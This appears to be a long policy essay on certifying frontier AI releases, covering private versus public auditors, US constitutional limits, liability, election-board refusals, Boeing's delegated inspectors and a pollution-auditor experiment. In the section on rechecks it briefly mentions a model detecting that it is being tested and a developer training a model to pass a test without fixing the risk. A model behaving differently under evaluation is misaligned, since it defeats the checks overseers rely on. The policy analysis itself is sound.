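A single official can handle the caseload of several developers, but only if someone else has already run the tests. If eight developers each release four models a year and each file takes five working days, she has 160 days of work a year. She needs a deputy to cover holidays and illness, but not a department.

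In the last form, an official who signs whatever the auditor sends her adds little besides delay. She should repeat the checks on a random sample of files. If she rechecks one file in four, an auditor who falsifies five files has about a 76% chance of being caught at least once.

### What nine other regimes do

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) is the most systematic comparison of public and private auditing for this purpose. It covers nine regimes, eight in the United States and one in the EU, and splits every audit into three tasks: developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. A public body can do one of these and leave the others to private firms.

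They then derived a three-step logic for deciding who should audit:

1. **Criticality.** Ask how much harm outsiders could suffer, how uncertain the risk is, how costly it is to verify the company's claims, and how sensitive the information is. High answers call for a public body, or an auditor appointed by one.
2. **Efficiency.** Ask who has the staff, skills and access, or could build them. This matters more when criticality is low, and a large number of audits favours private firms.
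3. **Suitable auditors.** Choose the type of auditor whose strengths match the first two answers.

Stein and colleagues scored each industry from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on the criticality factors and other factors, including market concentration, specialised skills and public concern.

| Regime | Average score | Who does the work | Public auditing staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 2.66 | Public bodies judge evidence that they and the operators collect | 40 |
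| Aircraft safety | 2.43 | Public bodies are heavily involved in all three tasks | 1,800 |
| Medical devices | 2.29 | The Food and Drug Administration assesses products directly | 1,200 |
| Company accounts | 1.43 | Private auditors do most of it | Under 30 |
| Radio devices | 1.43 | Private auditors collect and judge evidence, and a public body oversees them | Under 30 |

The other four were large online platforms (2.0), the cybersecurity of defence contractors and of power grids (1.86 each), and financial securities (1.5). Frontier AI's score ranged from 1.7, below power grid cybersecurity, to 2.86, above nuclear cybersecurity. The scores therefore don't settle where AI belongs, and a reader who thinks the catastrophic risks are exaggerated could use the same method to defend private auditing.

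Stein and colleagues want public bodies directly involved in model evaluations that concern critical risks, need access to a model's internal workings, or expose sensitive information such as how to make a biological weapon. Private firms under public oversight could do governance audits, most security audits, and benchmarks that need only a model's ordinary inputs and outputs.

The study describes who audits what but doesn't measure whether the audits work. It assumes that a regime is effective when the auditor's characteristics fit the industry, so it can't show that aviation would be less safe with private auditors. Its advice on evaluations is still sensible, because a government has good reasons to limit how many private firms learn how to extract weapons advice from a model.

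Running a test on a model without its safeguards is highly critical work. The procedural certifier has the less critical task of checking that the resulting report is in the file and records a score of 9. The tester and the certifier can therefore be different kinds of body, and the case for using a public body is stronger for the tester.

### How many auditors there are, and who pays them

Nobody has an official count of qualified frontier AI auditors. California's designation and registration schemes haven't produced a list yet, and the federal licensing scheme is still a bill.

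The available evidence suggests auditors are scarce. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team, because a role missing from the audit team can't be audited. Few firms could meet that standard for a frontier laboratory. Chiodo says he has audited around 30 AI companies, but that group is much broader than the handful of companies training frontier models. On the public side, Britain's AI Security Institute said in 2025 that it had more than 100 technical staff.

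Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body auditing AI directly in a jurisdiction like the US would need hundreds of staff. Their method, scaling staff numbers in other industries to a $25 billion AI industry, is very rough. For example, it turns nuclear cybersecurity's 40 staff into 1,250 to 2,000. It is easier to work from their assumption that gathering evidence on a single threat may take up to a dozen people. If each of 32 models a year needed tests for four threats, and each team of 12 spent a month on its test, the work would occupy 128 people full time. That supports the estimate of "hundreds" if there are also managers, security staff and some slack, though the figures for models and months are invented.

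Developers usually pay, as they would under both the Illinois law and the House bill. METR has followed a different policy, taking no payment from AI companies for its evaluations while accepting free access to models and computing credits. Stein and colleagues recommend paying public bodies and outside auditors from a mix of public money and industry fees, which would at least stop the developer from choosing who gets its money. (In an experiment in India, pollution auditors reported more accurately after changes that included paying them from a central fund.)

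Outside assessors can also become too close to a company without being paid by it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that outside evaluators work inside frontier companies with access like that of the companies' own risk teams. Krywko reports that Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo shares the worry but thinks auditors need access to people above all, since a million documents can be as useless as none. A procedural certifier largely avoids this dilemma because she needs particular documents and a way to authenticate them, and can do most of her work outside the company.

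### Why a private firm may check but not decide

The US Constitution gives federal legislative power to Congress and executive power to the President. Courts have long held that Congress can't hand government power to a private body unless an agency stays in charge, a rule called the private nondelegation doctrine.

In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a scheme that passed this test. The Federal Communications Commission runs a fund that subsidises phone and internet services. A private company estimates how much money the fund will need, and the Commission uses the estimate to set the charge that telecommunications companies pay. FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026) explains that the scheme was lawful because the company was advisory and subordinate. Under the Commission's rules, the company's figures count as approved if the Commission does nothing for 14 days,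 but the Court still treated the Commission as the decision-maker.

Horseracing shows where the limit on giving regulatory power to a private body might be. In 2020 Congress let a private non-profit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety, overseen by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). At first the FTC had to approve any rule consistent with the statute, even if it disagreed with the policy. When people objected to a rule about horseshoes, the FTC told them it had no power to question the Authority's view. In 2022 a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, held that this arrangement was unconstitutional. Congress then let the FTC change the Authority's rules, and three appeals courts have since accepted the rulemaking arrangement.

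The courts still disagree about enforcement. In *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, Duncan (2026) wrote for the Fifth Circuit that letting the Authority investigate, search, fine and sue without the FTC's agreement was unconstitutional. The FTC could review a fine only after the Authority had enforced the law, and some people would settle before their case reached the FTC. Duncan compared this to a city that lets car enthusiasts stop and ticket speeding drivers and has the mayor review the fines, where anyone would say that the enthusiasts enforce the speed limit.

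The Sixth Circuit disagrees, because the FTC can use its rulemaking power to control how the Authority enforces the law. The Eighth Circuit also upheld the arrangement in 2024. FBT Gibbons reports that the Fifth Circuit put its own ruling on hold while the Authority seeks Supreme Court review. The states that lost in the Sixth Circuit have also asked for review, and responses were due on August 28, according to the Supreme Court docket in *Oklahoma v. United States* (2026). Anyone drafting a private role should check what the Court did next.

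The closest precedent for a private certificate is *Texas v. Rettig* (2021), which Duncan cites for the test. The federal health department could approve certain state Medicaid contracts only if a private actuary certified the payment rates as sound. Texas argued that this gave the actuaries government power, but the Fifth Circuit disagreed because the department had accepted the actuaries' standards and kept final authority over the contracts. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2022, although three justices said it raised an important question.

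A private auditor who reports that condition 7 is unmet, and whose report an official must then adopt, looks a good deal like the actuary. If the auditor's refusal itself blocks the release and the developer can only appeal afterwards, the auditor looks more like the horseracing Authority. A closed list of conditions helps, since the auditor has no policy of its own to impose, but Duncan's objection was about who acts first, and a list doesn't answer that. A safer clause would be:

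> A licensed auditor shall report whether the file meets each condition in Schedule 1. The report has no legal effect until the Certifier adopts it. The Certifier may repeat any check, and shall adopt or correct the report within five working days.

The statute should also copy the powers that the Securities and Exchange Commission has over the private body that polices stockbrokers. FBT Gibbons lists three that the FTC lacks over the Authority: enforcing the rules itself, revoking the body's registration and dismissing its directors. For AI, the equivalent powers would let the agency do the check itself, revoke an auditor's licence and disqualify an individual signer. These limits apply to federal statutes. A state statute must comply with that state's own constitution, and some state courts are stricter about private delegation than others.

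### Appointing an official

The Constitution also regulates how federal "officers" get their jobs. An officer is someone who holds a continuing post and exercises significant authority. The President appoints the most senior ones with the Senate's consent. Congress can let the President alone, a court or the head of a department appoint "inferior officers", who work under a more senior officer's supervision.

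It isn't clear whether a procedural certifier would be an officer. She makes no policy, so she might be an ordinary employee, but her refusal could stop a release worth billions of dollars. The safe course is for the Secretary of Commerce to appoint her personally, which is valid whether or not she is an officer. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), agency staff had appointed a judge whom the commissioners should have appointed, and the Supreme Court gave the losing party a new hearing before a different judge. If the certifier were improperly appointed, a developer denied a certificate, or a rival challenging one, could try the same argument.

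An inferior officer also needs a superior who can review her final decisions, as the Supreme Court held for patent judges in *United States v. Arthrex* (2021). This review need not restore discretion, because the statute can bind the superior to the same list. The superior could then correct a misread test score but could not waive the limit.

These rules normally don't apply to private auditors. Duncan held that they don't cover the horseracing Authority's directors, because the Authority isn't a government entity. But if Congress creates a new corporation and gives the government permanent power to appoint most of its board, courts may treat the corporation as part of the government, and the rules could then apply.

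### Dismissing an official

A law can protect a public certifier by allowing her dismissal only for misconduct. For federal posts, that protection became much less reliable on June 29, 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* 6–3.

President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the FTC, without claiming any of the grounds the statute required. The Supreme Court held that the statute's limit on removal was unconstitutional and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had allowed such limits. It reasoned that the President is responsible for all executive power and must be able to remove those who wield it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the President can probably now remove members of dozens of similar commissions at will. On the same day, the Court upheld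 removal protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of that institution's distinct history, a rationale that won't help an AI certifier.

Placing the certifier under an independent commission therefore no longer gives her much protection. Protecting her individually is risky but not hopeless. Before *Slaughter*, the Court recognised an exception for inferior officers with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority. A certifier with a closed list fits that description about as closely as a federal post can. However, the Congressional Research Service notes that *Slaughter* didn't settle the position of inferior officers, and parts of its reasoning count against them. The Court said an agency exercises executive power when it carries out Congress's instructions against private parties, and refusing a developer a certificate arguably does that.

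A drafter can include protection against dismissal and add a clause that keeps the rest of the statute in force if a court strikes the protection down. The rest of the statute matters more than the protection. A President can replace a regulator with one who has different policies, but a new certifier has to apply the same list as her predecessor, and a court can order her to do so. Dismissal could still cause delay or let the President install someone willing to sign falsely, so a named deputy should take over automatically, with the same deadlines.

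The Congressional Research Service suggests other ways for Congress to limit presidential influence, including Senate confirmation and a minimum number of commissioners for any decision. Both would work poorly for a certifier at a hold point, because an empty post would stop every release. The ruling doesn't govern state officials, so a state might be able to give its certifier stronger protection than Congress can.

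### Who pays for a mistake

Courts often protect officials from lawsuits over discretionary acts but leave them liable for ministerial ones. When an official has to weigh competing considerations, the threat of damages could make her timid, and a court would have to second-guess policy. A ministerial act has a right answer, so a court can find that she got it wrong without making policy judgments itself.

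*Berkovitz v. United States* (1988) applied this distinction to a product licence. Kevan Berkovitz, a baby, caught polio from an oral vaccine and was left almost completely paralysed. His family claimed that a federal agency had licensed the vaccine without first receiving test data that the manufacturer had to submit. The government relied on a rule that bars claims over discretionary functions, but the Supreme Court let the case continue because officials had no discretion to issue a licence without the required data. A certifier who signed without a required test report would be making much the same mistake.

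A certifier's liability for carelessness depends on whom she works for. A federal certifier would rarely pay damages personally, since the United States normally replaces the employee as defendant. Federal law also bars many misrepresentation claims against the government, so a customer who simply relied on a false certificate might lose. Protection for state officials varies, and a private auditor usually has only the protection its contracts and insurance provide.

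Personal liability would give a state certifier bad incentives. If a wrongful refusal cost a developer $3 million a day for ten days, a certifier earning $150,000 a year would owe 200 years' salary. She would be tempted to sign whenever a refusal might lead to a dispute. If sued, she would also have a reason to seek immunity by arguing that her job involved judgement after all. If a court agreed, developers would find it harder to compel a signature next time.

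The government can promise to pay in her place, known as an indemnity:

> The State shall pay any damages for an error in a certificate or refusal. The certifier shall repay them only if she knew that the statement was false.

Indemnifying a public official removes most of her financial reason to be careful, so the statute should rely on random rechecks and discipline instead. Complete immunity would be worse, because neither a developer nor an injured person could recover anything from the state.

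Private auditors can buy insurance, and an insurer might refuse to cover one that skips checks. But if a model causes $1 billion in damage and the auditor has a $20 million policy, the policy covers only 2% of the damage. A drafter could require a minimum policy for ordinary mistakes, such as copying a score wrongly, and keep the developer responsible for the harm its model causes. Granting auditors near-immunity to attract them to the market, as the House bill would do for IVOs, concedes a lot for a service that only checks facts.

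### Notified bodies in Europe

The EU already relies on private firms, such as TÜV Rheinland, for product certificates. Under the AI Act, a notifying authority in each member state assesses applicants' competence, independence and procedures. It then notifies the European Commission and the other member states, which can object. A notified body must carry liability insurance unless the state takes on the liability, and it can't have helped to design the systems it assesses.

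The national authority continues to monitor the notified body and can restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation, and the Commission can investigate the body's competence. This arrangement has more layers of supervision than most American proposals, but the manufacturer still generally chooses and pays the body, and supervision didn't prevent the breast implant scandal. The body also makes the certification decision itself, often using considerable judgement. An American drafter who copies the arrangement into a federal statute should add an official's signature, because the arrangement comes from Europe, where the American doctrine on private delegation doesn't apply.

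### Which form suits which certificate

| What the certificate states | Suitable form | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The required documents are in the file | Named official | Needs little expertise, and a court can order her to act |
| An accountable body has accepted this safety case | Named official | She checks a signature, a date and a fingerprint |
| The training run used fewer than a set number of operations | Private check, official signature | Auditors can trace bills and chip records |
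| The model's benchmark score is within the limit | Private check, official signature | Private laboratories can run standard tests without seeing the weights |
| The developer closed every critical security problem an outside firm found | Private check, official signature, or an agency unit if the findings are classified | The work resembles existing security audits |
| A test using weapons secrets or access to the weights gave a result within the limit | Agency unit | Few people should see the evidence |
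| Any of these facts, for publication only | Licensed private auditor | The signature doesn't exercise government power |

When a training run or release needs a federal certificate to go ahead, a private auditor should by default do the check, and a public official should then sign the certificate. This brings in technical staff the government may struggle to hire, and the certificate still takes legal effect through someone a court can order to act. If too few qualified auditors exist when the law takes effect, the legislature should start with the certificates that a named official can handle alone and add the others as auditors qualify.

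## Protecting the certifier from pressure

People may press a certifier to withhold a signature that is due or to give one that isn't. A rival developer or a politician who wants a moratorium would like her to refuse or stall. The developer wants her to sign, and a minister who has already announced the launch may want the same. A safeguard against one kind of pressure can make the other harder to resist. For example, a rule that makes it easy to replace a certifier who won't sign also helps anyone looking for someone who will sign falsely.

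American election boards have refused to sign certifications they were required to sign, often enough to show what makes such refusals fail. Evidence about certifiers who sign when they shouldn't comes mainly from Boeing and from an experiment with pollution auditors in India.

### Election boards that would not certify

In most American states, counties run elections and a local board certifies the totals. According to CREW's *A legal roadmap to protect the 2024 election*, courts settled around 1900 that certification is a ministerial duty, after partisan county officials had tried to avoid counting lawful votes. For most of the next century, few people outside the boards paid attention to certification.

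Protect Democracy's *Election Certification Is Not Optional* (2024) describes the election board's certification meeting in Wayne County, Michigan, which includes Detroit, as historically an uneventful administrative matter. But on November 17, 2020, the board's two Republicans voted against certifying and deadlocked the four-member board. They changed their votes a few hours later, after angry public comments. Donald Trump then phoned them. In 2023 the Detroit News reported on recordings of the call, in which Trump urged them not to sign the paperwork and the Republican Party's chair promised them lawyers. They left without signing and tried to take back their votes the next day, but the certification stood.

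Refusals spread in 2022. At least 22 county officials in battleground states voted to delay certification that year, nearly 30% more than in 2020, according to Brookings. These are some of the cases in which a board failed to certify:

| County | What happened | What ended it | Time from refusal to certification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wayne, Michigan, 2020 | 2–2 deadlock | Public anger | Hours |
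| Otero, New Mexico, 2022 primary | All three commissioners refused | An order from the state's highest court | Four days |
| Luzerne, Pennsylvania, 2022 | 2–2 deadlock with one abstention | The member who had abstained voted yes | Two days |
| Cochise, Arizona, 2022 | Two of three supervisors voted to delay | A trial judge's order | Three days |
| Washoe, Nevada, 2024 primary recounts | 3–2 vote against | The state asked its highest court to step in, and the board voted again | One week |

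Many of the officials had no complaint about their own county's votes. Couy Griffin, who kept voting no in Otero County even after the court order, said his vote wasn't based on any evidence. In Cochise County, Peggy Judd described the delay as a protest over the election in Maricopa County, more than 100 miles away (The Boston Globe's *GOP-controlled county in Arizona holds up election results* (2022)).

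Arizona's secretary of state sued Cochise County on the day of the vote. Three days later, Judge Casey McGinley ordered the supervisors to meet that day and gave them until 5 p.m. Judd and the board's Democrat voted to certify, while Tom Crosby, the other Republican, stayed away. The New Republic's *After Needless Delay, GOP-Controlled Arizona County Certifies Election Results* notes that the county had voted heavily Republican. If the state had left out its votes, a Republican would have lost a seat in Congress.

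The prosecutions took far longer. A grand jury indicted Crosby and Judd in 2023. Judd took a plea deal in October 2024, but Crosby was still fighting two felony charges, conspiracy and interference with an election officer, in September 2026 (Arizona Daily Star's *Lawyers for indicted Cochise supervisor slam lead investigator*). His lawyers had challenged the credibility of the state's former lead investigator, and the state replied that the challenge came too late (Riley 2026, *State argues against indicted Cochise County supervisor's motion*). ProPublica found that few of the officials who refused to certify results in 2022 faced any consequences, although every result was eventually certified. North Carolina's state elections board did remove two county board members in 2023.

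### The arguments for refusing

Supporters of local discretion have a serious argument that a board has little purpose if it must sign regardless of what it finds. The lawyer Kory Langhofer told the Associated Press that elected supervisors need some discretion to police elections, because the system is stronger with "multiple eyes on it" (PBS News).

Julie Adams, a Republican on the election board of Fulton County, Georgia, abstained from certifying the 2024 primaries and sued for the right to refuse certification and to examine more records. In October 2024 Judge Robert McBurney ruled that no board member may refuse to certify or abstain "under any circumstance", even on suspicion of fraud. Members may inspect election documents, but a delay in getting them isn't a reason to withhold certification (PBS News). McBurney objected that Adams's reading of the law would let members act as "investigator,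 prosecutor, jury, and judge".

The Georgia Court of Appeals agreed in July 2025. Board members may examine the documents listed in the law and report concerns to the authorities, but may not refuse to certify over them. Candidates can seek a recount or go to court after certification, and the board recertifies if the totals change (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025)). This answers Langhofer fairly well, because the board's review is useful for letting members report what they see, which doesn't require a veto.

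In August 2024, Georgia's State Election Board adopted a rule defining certification as a statement made "after reasonable inquiry". A county board member who wanted to refuse to certify could always have called for more inquiry. The state's highest court struck the rule down in June 2025 because the State Election Board had exceeded its powers. An AI regulator could create the same problem through guidance, so the statute should say that no rule or guidance may add to what the certifier has to check.

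### November 2026

The midterms on November 3, 2026 were much calmer. No Arizona county tried to avoid certifying, unlike in 2020 and 2022, according to KJZZ's *Arizona’s leaders certify midterm results. Counties don't claim fraud* (2026). In Texas, a federal judge dismissed a Republican suit to delay the results, calling it "speculation layered on speculation" (The Daily Beast's *Trump Judge Humiliates Sore Loser Republicans*).

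Officials elsewhere still faced requests to delay certification. A former Michigan state senator wanted an audit of voting machines first. When a board member asked whether he had evidence that votes had been affected, he said he couldn't have any without inspecting the machines (CBS News' *Michigan Board of State Canvassers certifiy midterm electon results* (2026)). The board certified unanimously. Utah Republicans asked for an investigation of, among other things, the paper used for ballots. Lieutenant Governor Deidre Henderson replied that the state board only computes and determines the vote, and has "no other statutory duty or obligation to look into anything else" (KSL's *Utah board votes unanimously to certify the midterm election results*). Because the board's duties were so narrow, she could give the same short answer to anyone who made such a request.

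Republican board members in six Colorado counties refused to certify the midterm results. Their refusals had no effect because certification there requires only a majority of signatures (Robinson, 2026, *Republicans In Colorado refuse to certify midterm results*). One of them, David Brown of Boulder County, said he had no evidence of wrongdoing but objected that "certification implies confidence" and that his board couldn't check much of the system it was certifying, including the software and the chain of custody. He also complained that officials asked the board to trust assurances that someone else had dealt with those matters (Hausmann, 2026, *Local Colorado officials won’t certify midterms, showing denialism’s hold on GOP*).

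Brown's remedy was unlawful, but he had identified a real weakness in the word "certify". AI certifiers could easily feel the same, perhaps with better reason, since a list of tests for a frontier model will leave out far more than a ballot count does. The certificate should therefore disclaim the confidence that Brown thought his signature would imply:

> I checked the 12 conditions in Schedule 1. I express no confidence in anything else.

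This won't satisfy a certifier who rejects the list itself. *El Paso County, CO Board Member Refuses to Certify Primary Election*, a post on the blog newsfromunderground, reports that after the county's June primary a Republican board member wrote on the form that compliance with a Colorado statute "provides insufficient grounds to certify this election". A certifier who holds that view of an AI law should be able to withdraw from a file without giving reasons. Her deputy would then take over under the original deadline.

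### Why the refusals were short-lived

The law set a deadline and used "shall", so a judge didn't have to decide whether the election had gone well. State officials had also settled many of the possible disputes beforehand. Arizona's election manual says county boards have "no authority" to reject results. In May 2024, after two members of a Michigan county board hinted that they might refuse to certify, the state's elections director wrote to remind the board that certification is nondiscretionary and that wilful neglect of duty is a crime (Protect Democracy, 2026). A letter like this takes little effort to write, and a nervous official can show it to the people pressuring her.

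It was also clear who could sue. In Arizona, any "party beneficially interested" can ask a court to compel certification, and so can the secretary of state, as chief election officer (Protect Democracy (2026)). If officials still refuse, courts can direct someone else to certify, according to Muller in the *William & Mary Law Review*. Most of the refusals in the table needed several votes to succeed, and the refusals in Wayne and Cochise ended when members changed their minds.

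People could also pursue doubts about a result after certification, through recounts and court contests. On November 23, 2026, the board in Lucas County, Ohio, certified a Republican's 40-vote win in a state legislative race. It later found that 2,567 early votes were missing from the count and amended the result to a 312-vote Democratic lead, as The Blaze's *'Complete disbelief'* (2026) reports. The Republican questioned whether the change was legal. The board corrected its mistaken certificate before anyone took office.

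An AI certifier can't rely as much on courts to correct a mistake later, because a court can't recall copied model weights. This makes "sign now and correct it later" a much weaker reply to someone who wants more time. The release deadline should therefore come after the slower checks, including any repeated tests. A single certifier also has no colleagues to outvote her, so her deputy is essential.

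Courts can cause delay too. Clark County, Indiana, had to certify by November 16, 2026. The local Democratic chair sued that day over uncounted ballots at a polling place with technical problems, and a temporary restraining order stopped the clerk from signing until the start of December (Indiana Public Media's *Clark County clerk certifies election results after delay caused by lawsuit* (2026)). The lawsuit may have had merit, but a rival AI developer could use the same device to hold up a launch for two weeks. A statute can limit this:

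> If a court order stops the certifier from signing, the order lapses after five working days unless the court finds that the file probably fails a numbered condition.

### Boeing employees who signed for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some manufacturers approve parts of their own work. Selected Boeing employees, now called unit members, check designs and aircraft on the FAA's behalf while Boeing continues to pay them. This gives the FAA thousands of hours of engineering expertise that it would struggle to hire. But a unit member may have to refuse something her own company badly wants.

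Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The House transportation committee's final report on the aircraft, from September 2020, includes an internal Boeing survey of employees doing certification work. In November 2016, while the MAX was being certified, 39% of 523 respondents said they perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. The survey asked about potential pressure, so the 39% doesn't show how many people approved something they should have rejected. The 29% is arguably more worrying, because it suggests that reports from staff would understate the problem.

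Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The Act made several changes to the system:

- The FAA must approve each new unit member, where Boeing had previously made most of the choices itself.
- The FAA assigns its own staff as advisers to unit members, which gives them a contact outside the company.
- A supervisor at a manufacturer of large passenger aircraft who interferes with a unit member can face a civil penalty.
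- Employees of aircraft manufacturers get stronger protection for reporting safety problems.
- A panel of outside experts must review the safety culture of companies with delegated powers.

The Act's definition of interference covers harassment, threats and other behaviour that a reasonable person would see as meant to influence the unit member improperly. It also covers giving her other duties that conflict with her work for the FAA. This second part is more original and probably more useful, because a manager can prevent a careful inspection by filling the unit member's week with other work.

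These changes didn't end the problem. In 2021 an FAA official wrote to Boeing that about 35% of unit members in an FAA survey had reported pressure or other obstacles. The FAA had spoken to only 32 of roughly 1,400 members, so even if it chose them at random, the true share could have been from about 20% to 50%. It also asked different questions from the 2016 survey, so the 35% can't be compared with the 39% reported then.

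In February 2024, after more than 250 interviews, the expert panel reported that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation. But opportunities remained, particularly in decisions about salary and in the rankings that determine whom Boeing furloughs first. Managers can put pressure on employees who know how those rankings work without threatening them. In September 2025 the FAA proposed $3.1 million in fines against Boeing for a range of violations. It alleged that an employee had pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX to meet the delivery schedule, even though the unit member had determined that the aircraft didn't comply.

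It is encouraging that the unit member in this last case had reached the right answer and that the regulator found out. But the case also shows that banning interference doesn't remove the pressure of a delivery date. An AI statute that let a developer's own staff sign certificates would need at least the Boeing protections, and the signer would still be paid by the company she was checking. There is little reason to accept this for a procedural role, because someone outside the company can compare a test report with a list, whereas aircraft certification needs people who know the aircraft.

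### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there had needed an annual audit from a private firm, which visited several times a year to measure air and water pollution and sent its report to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

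As safeguards, the rules already required auditors to be certified, limited how many plants each could take on, and barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors still reported many readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were higher. Under the old system, they reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, a common kind of air pollution, while independent measurements showed that 59% did.

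The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurement and a modest profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings soon afterwards, known as back-checks.
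4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the back-checks.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading complied with the limit. Many auditors worked under both systems at once, and the same firms reported more honestly for the plants in the new system, so the difference came from the incentives and not from the researchers choosing better auditors.

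A survey at the end of the experiment also found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the others, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. A standard deviation measures how much readings vary from plant to plant, so the average improvement was modest, but it came entirely from changing who chose, paid and checked the auditor. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015.

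The results suggest a weakness in the US House of Representatives bill. The bill bars a large developer from tying its compliance auditor's pay to the audit's results, and bars either from having a financial interest in the other. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can replace it the next year, so a flat fee doesn't help much when the auditor knows that it will probably lose the next four fees if it writes a bad report.

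### What Gujarat can't show about AI developers

The experiment tested its changes together, so it doesn't show how much central payment would achieve without back-checks. This matters because a legislature is likely to adopt only the cheapest part.

It also relied on a large sample, and there are too few frontier developers to repeat it properly with them. Suppose eight took part in a similar trial, four under each system. Even if all four audits under the new system were honest and all four others were false, that split would arise by chance about 3% of the time. Any weaker result, such as three honest audits against none, would not be statistically significant by the usual standard.

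Random assignment is weaker when there are few auditors. If only three firms are qualified, a developer can offer all of them lucrative consulting work, knowing that one will be its auditor. The statute would have to ban that work as well, perhaps for two years after each audit. A developer might also have a good reason to reject a firm, for example because it advises a rival, and each exclusion makes the assignment more predictable.

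Back-checking also needs to change for AI audits. Rechecking 20% of readings disciplines an auditor who takes dozens of them, but an AI auditor who handles only four files a year has a 41% chance (0.8^4) that none will be rechecked. With so few files, the regulator can recheck them all. Each recheck is harder than in Gujarat, where college staff could put a probe into the same chimney soon after the auditor, because a second laboratory needs the same model version and settings, and the model may detect that it is being tested.

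The plants' response may not carry over to AI developers at all. A factory can install a filter and reduce its emissions. A developer whose model fails a test for weapons knowledge may be able to fix the problem, but may find it easier to train the model to pass the test without fixing it. Better-paid auditors would report the score honestly either way.

The most transferable lesson from Gujarat may be to look for results clustered just below the limit. If models are allowed to complete at most 10 of 40 tasks, and one laboratory's results are a long run of nines and tens while another's vary more widely, that would be a reason to repeat the first laboratory's tests. At a few dozen releases a year, though, the pattern could take several years to appear.

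### Losing a licence when a verified model fails

The House bill would put a different kind of pressure on IVOs, the licensed assessors of the largest developers. The Under Secretary's regulations must require that an IVO lose its licence if models it "verified" fail, or have failed, to achieve acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation. The IVO can keep its licence only if it shows that it identified the problem in a report, that it recommended adequate corrective action, and that the failure happened because the developer didn't act on the recommendation. The failure must also not be attributable to any deficiency in the IVO's own assessment or methods.

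There is a decent case for this. An IVO's client pays it and would usually prefer good news, and the threat of losing its licence counteracts that pressure. The bill would also make IVOs almost immune from lawsuits, so the licence would be one of the few things an IVO could lose. A rule about outcomes also rewards care that nobody knew how to specify in advance, because it gives an assessor a strong reason to follow up a strange result outside its planned tests. The exception is sensible because without it an IVO would be penalised when a developer ignored its warning.

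But the exception doesn't cover careful work that missed something. If an IVO used the best available methods and a danger appeared that no method could have found, it has no report of the danger to show and loses its licence. It also loses its licence if it found the problem and the developer did everything it recommended, but the recommendation proved inadequate. The Under Secretary would judge failure by the bill's weighing of benefits against risks after something had gone wrong, and most people judge a risk as larger once they know the harm happened.

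Even a good IVO could verify a model that later fails. If it verifies six models a year for five years, and each has an independent 2% chance of a failure that nobody could have foreseen, the chance of at least one such failure is about 45%. It would therefore be rational for the IVO to list every conceivable weakness in every report. A developer given 200 recommendations can't tell which 10 matter and won't implement them all, so the IVO can blame any later failure on the developer.

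The clause also gives an IVO reasons both to admit a mistake and to hide it. A supplemental report can count as a warning for the exception, so an IVO that has missed something has reason to file one quickly. But the report may also be evidence that the original assessment was deficient, which would defeat the exception. The IVO will therefore be tempted to describe an old problem as a new one.

The threat of revocation may not be credible anyway. If one of only three licensed firms loses its licence, the market loses a third of its certifiers. The collapse of Arthur Andersen in 2002 reduced the largest accounting firms from five to four, and regulators have had reason to worry about losing another since. A severe penalty would also discourage new firms from entering. Broadband Breakfast reports that a September 2026 paper co-written by Miranda Bogen warns about capture and "regulatory moats",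 and a licensing system with very few licensed firms would be exposed to both.

For IVOs, who judge adequacy, the revocation ground is defensible if Congress adds an exception for careful work and lets the Under Secretary suspend a licence instead of revoking it. For a procedural certifier, it would be a mistake. She would answer for the model's safety while having no power to consider it, so she'd start to look beyond the list for reasons to refuse. The ground for losing her post or licence should depend only on what she signed:

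> The Secretary shall revoke the licence of any certifier who, within 24 months, signs two statements that repeating the listed check would have shown to be false. Harm caused by a certified model is not a ground for revocation.

The second sentence will look terrible after a disaster, when the public wants someone to blame, so the statute needs to include it before then and name the body responsible for the judgement.

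### Who controls an evaluator's findings

An evaluator that can't publish has little protection against a company that dislikes its results. This became a public dispute in the autumn of 2026, when frontier companies began inviting in outside evaluators. An opinion piece in Financial Express reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants evaluators to publish key findings without editorial control by the company, and that OpenAI has called for editorial independence. Its author suspects that neither company wants this independence to include deciding what the public learns.

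The piece doesn't identify a finding that either company suppressed, and the companies' stated positions are closer to the author's than its tone suggests. The contracts are better evidence than these statements. The limits on what Apollo Research can publish from its conversations with OpenAI employees, for instance, might protect candor or hide an embarrassing finding, and outsiders will find it hard to tell which.

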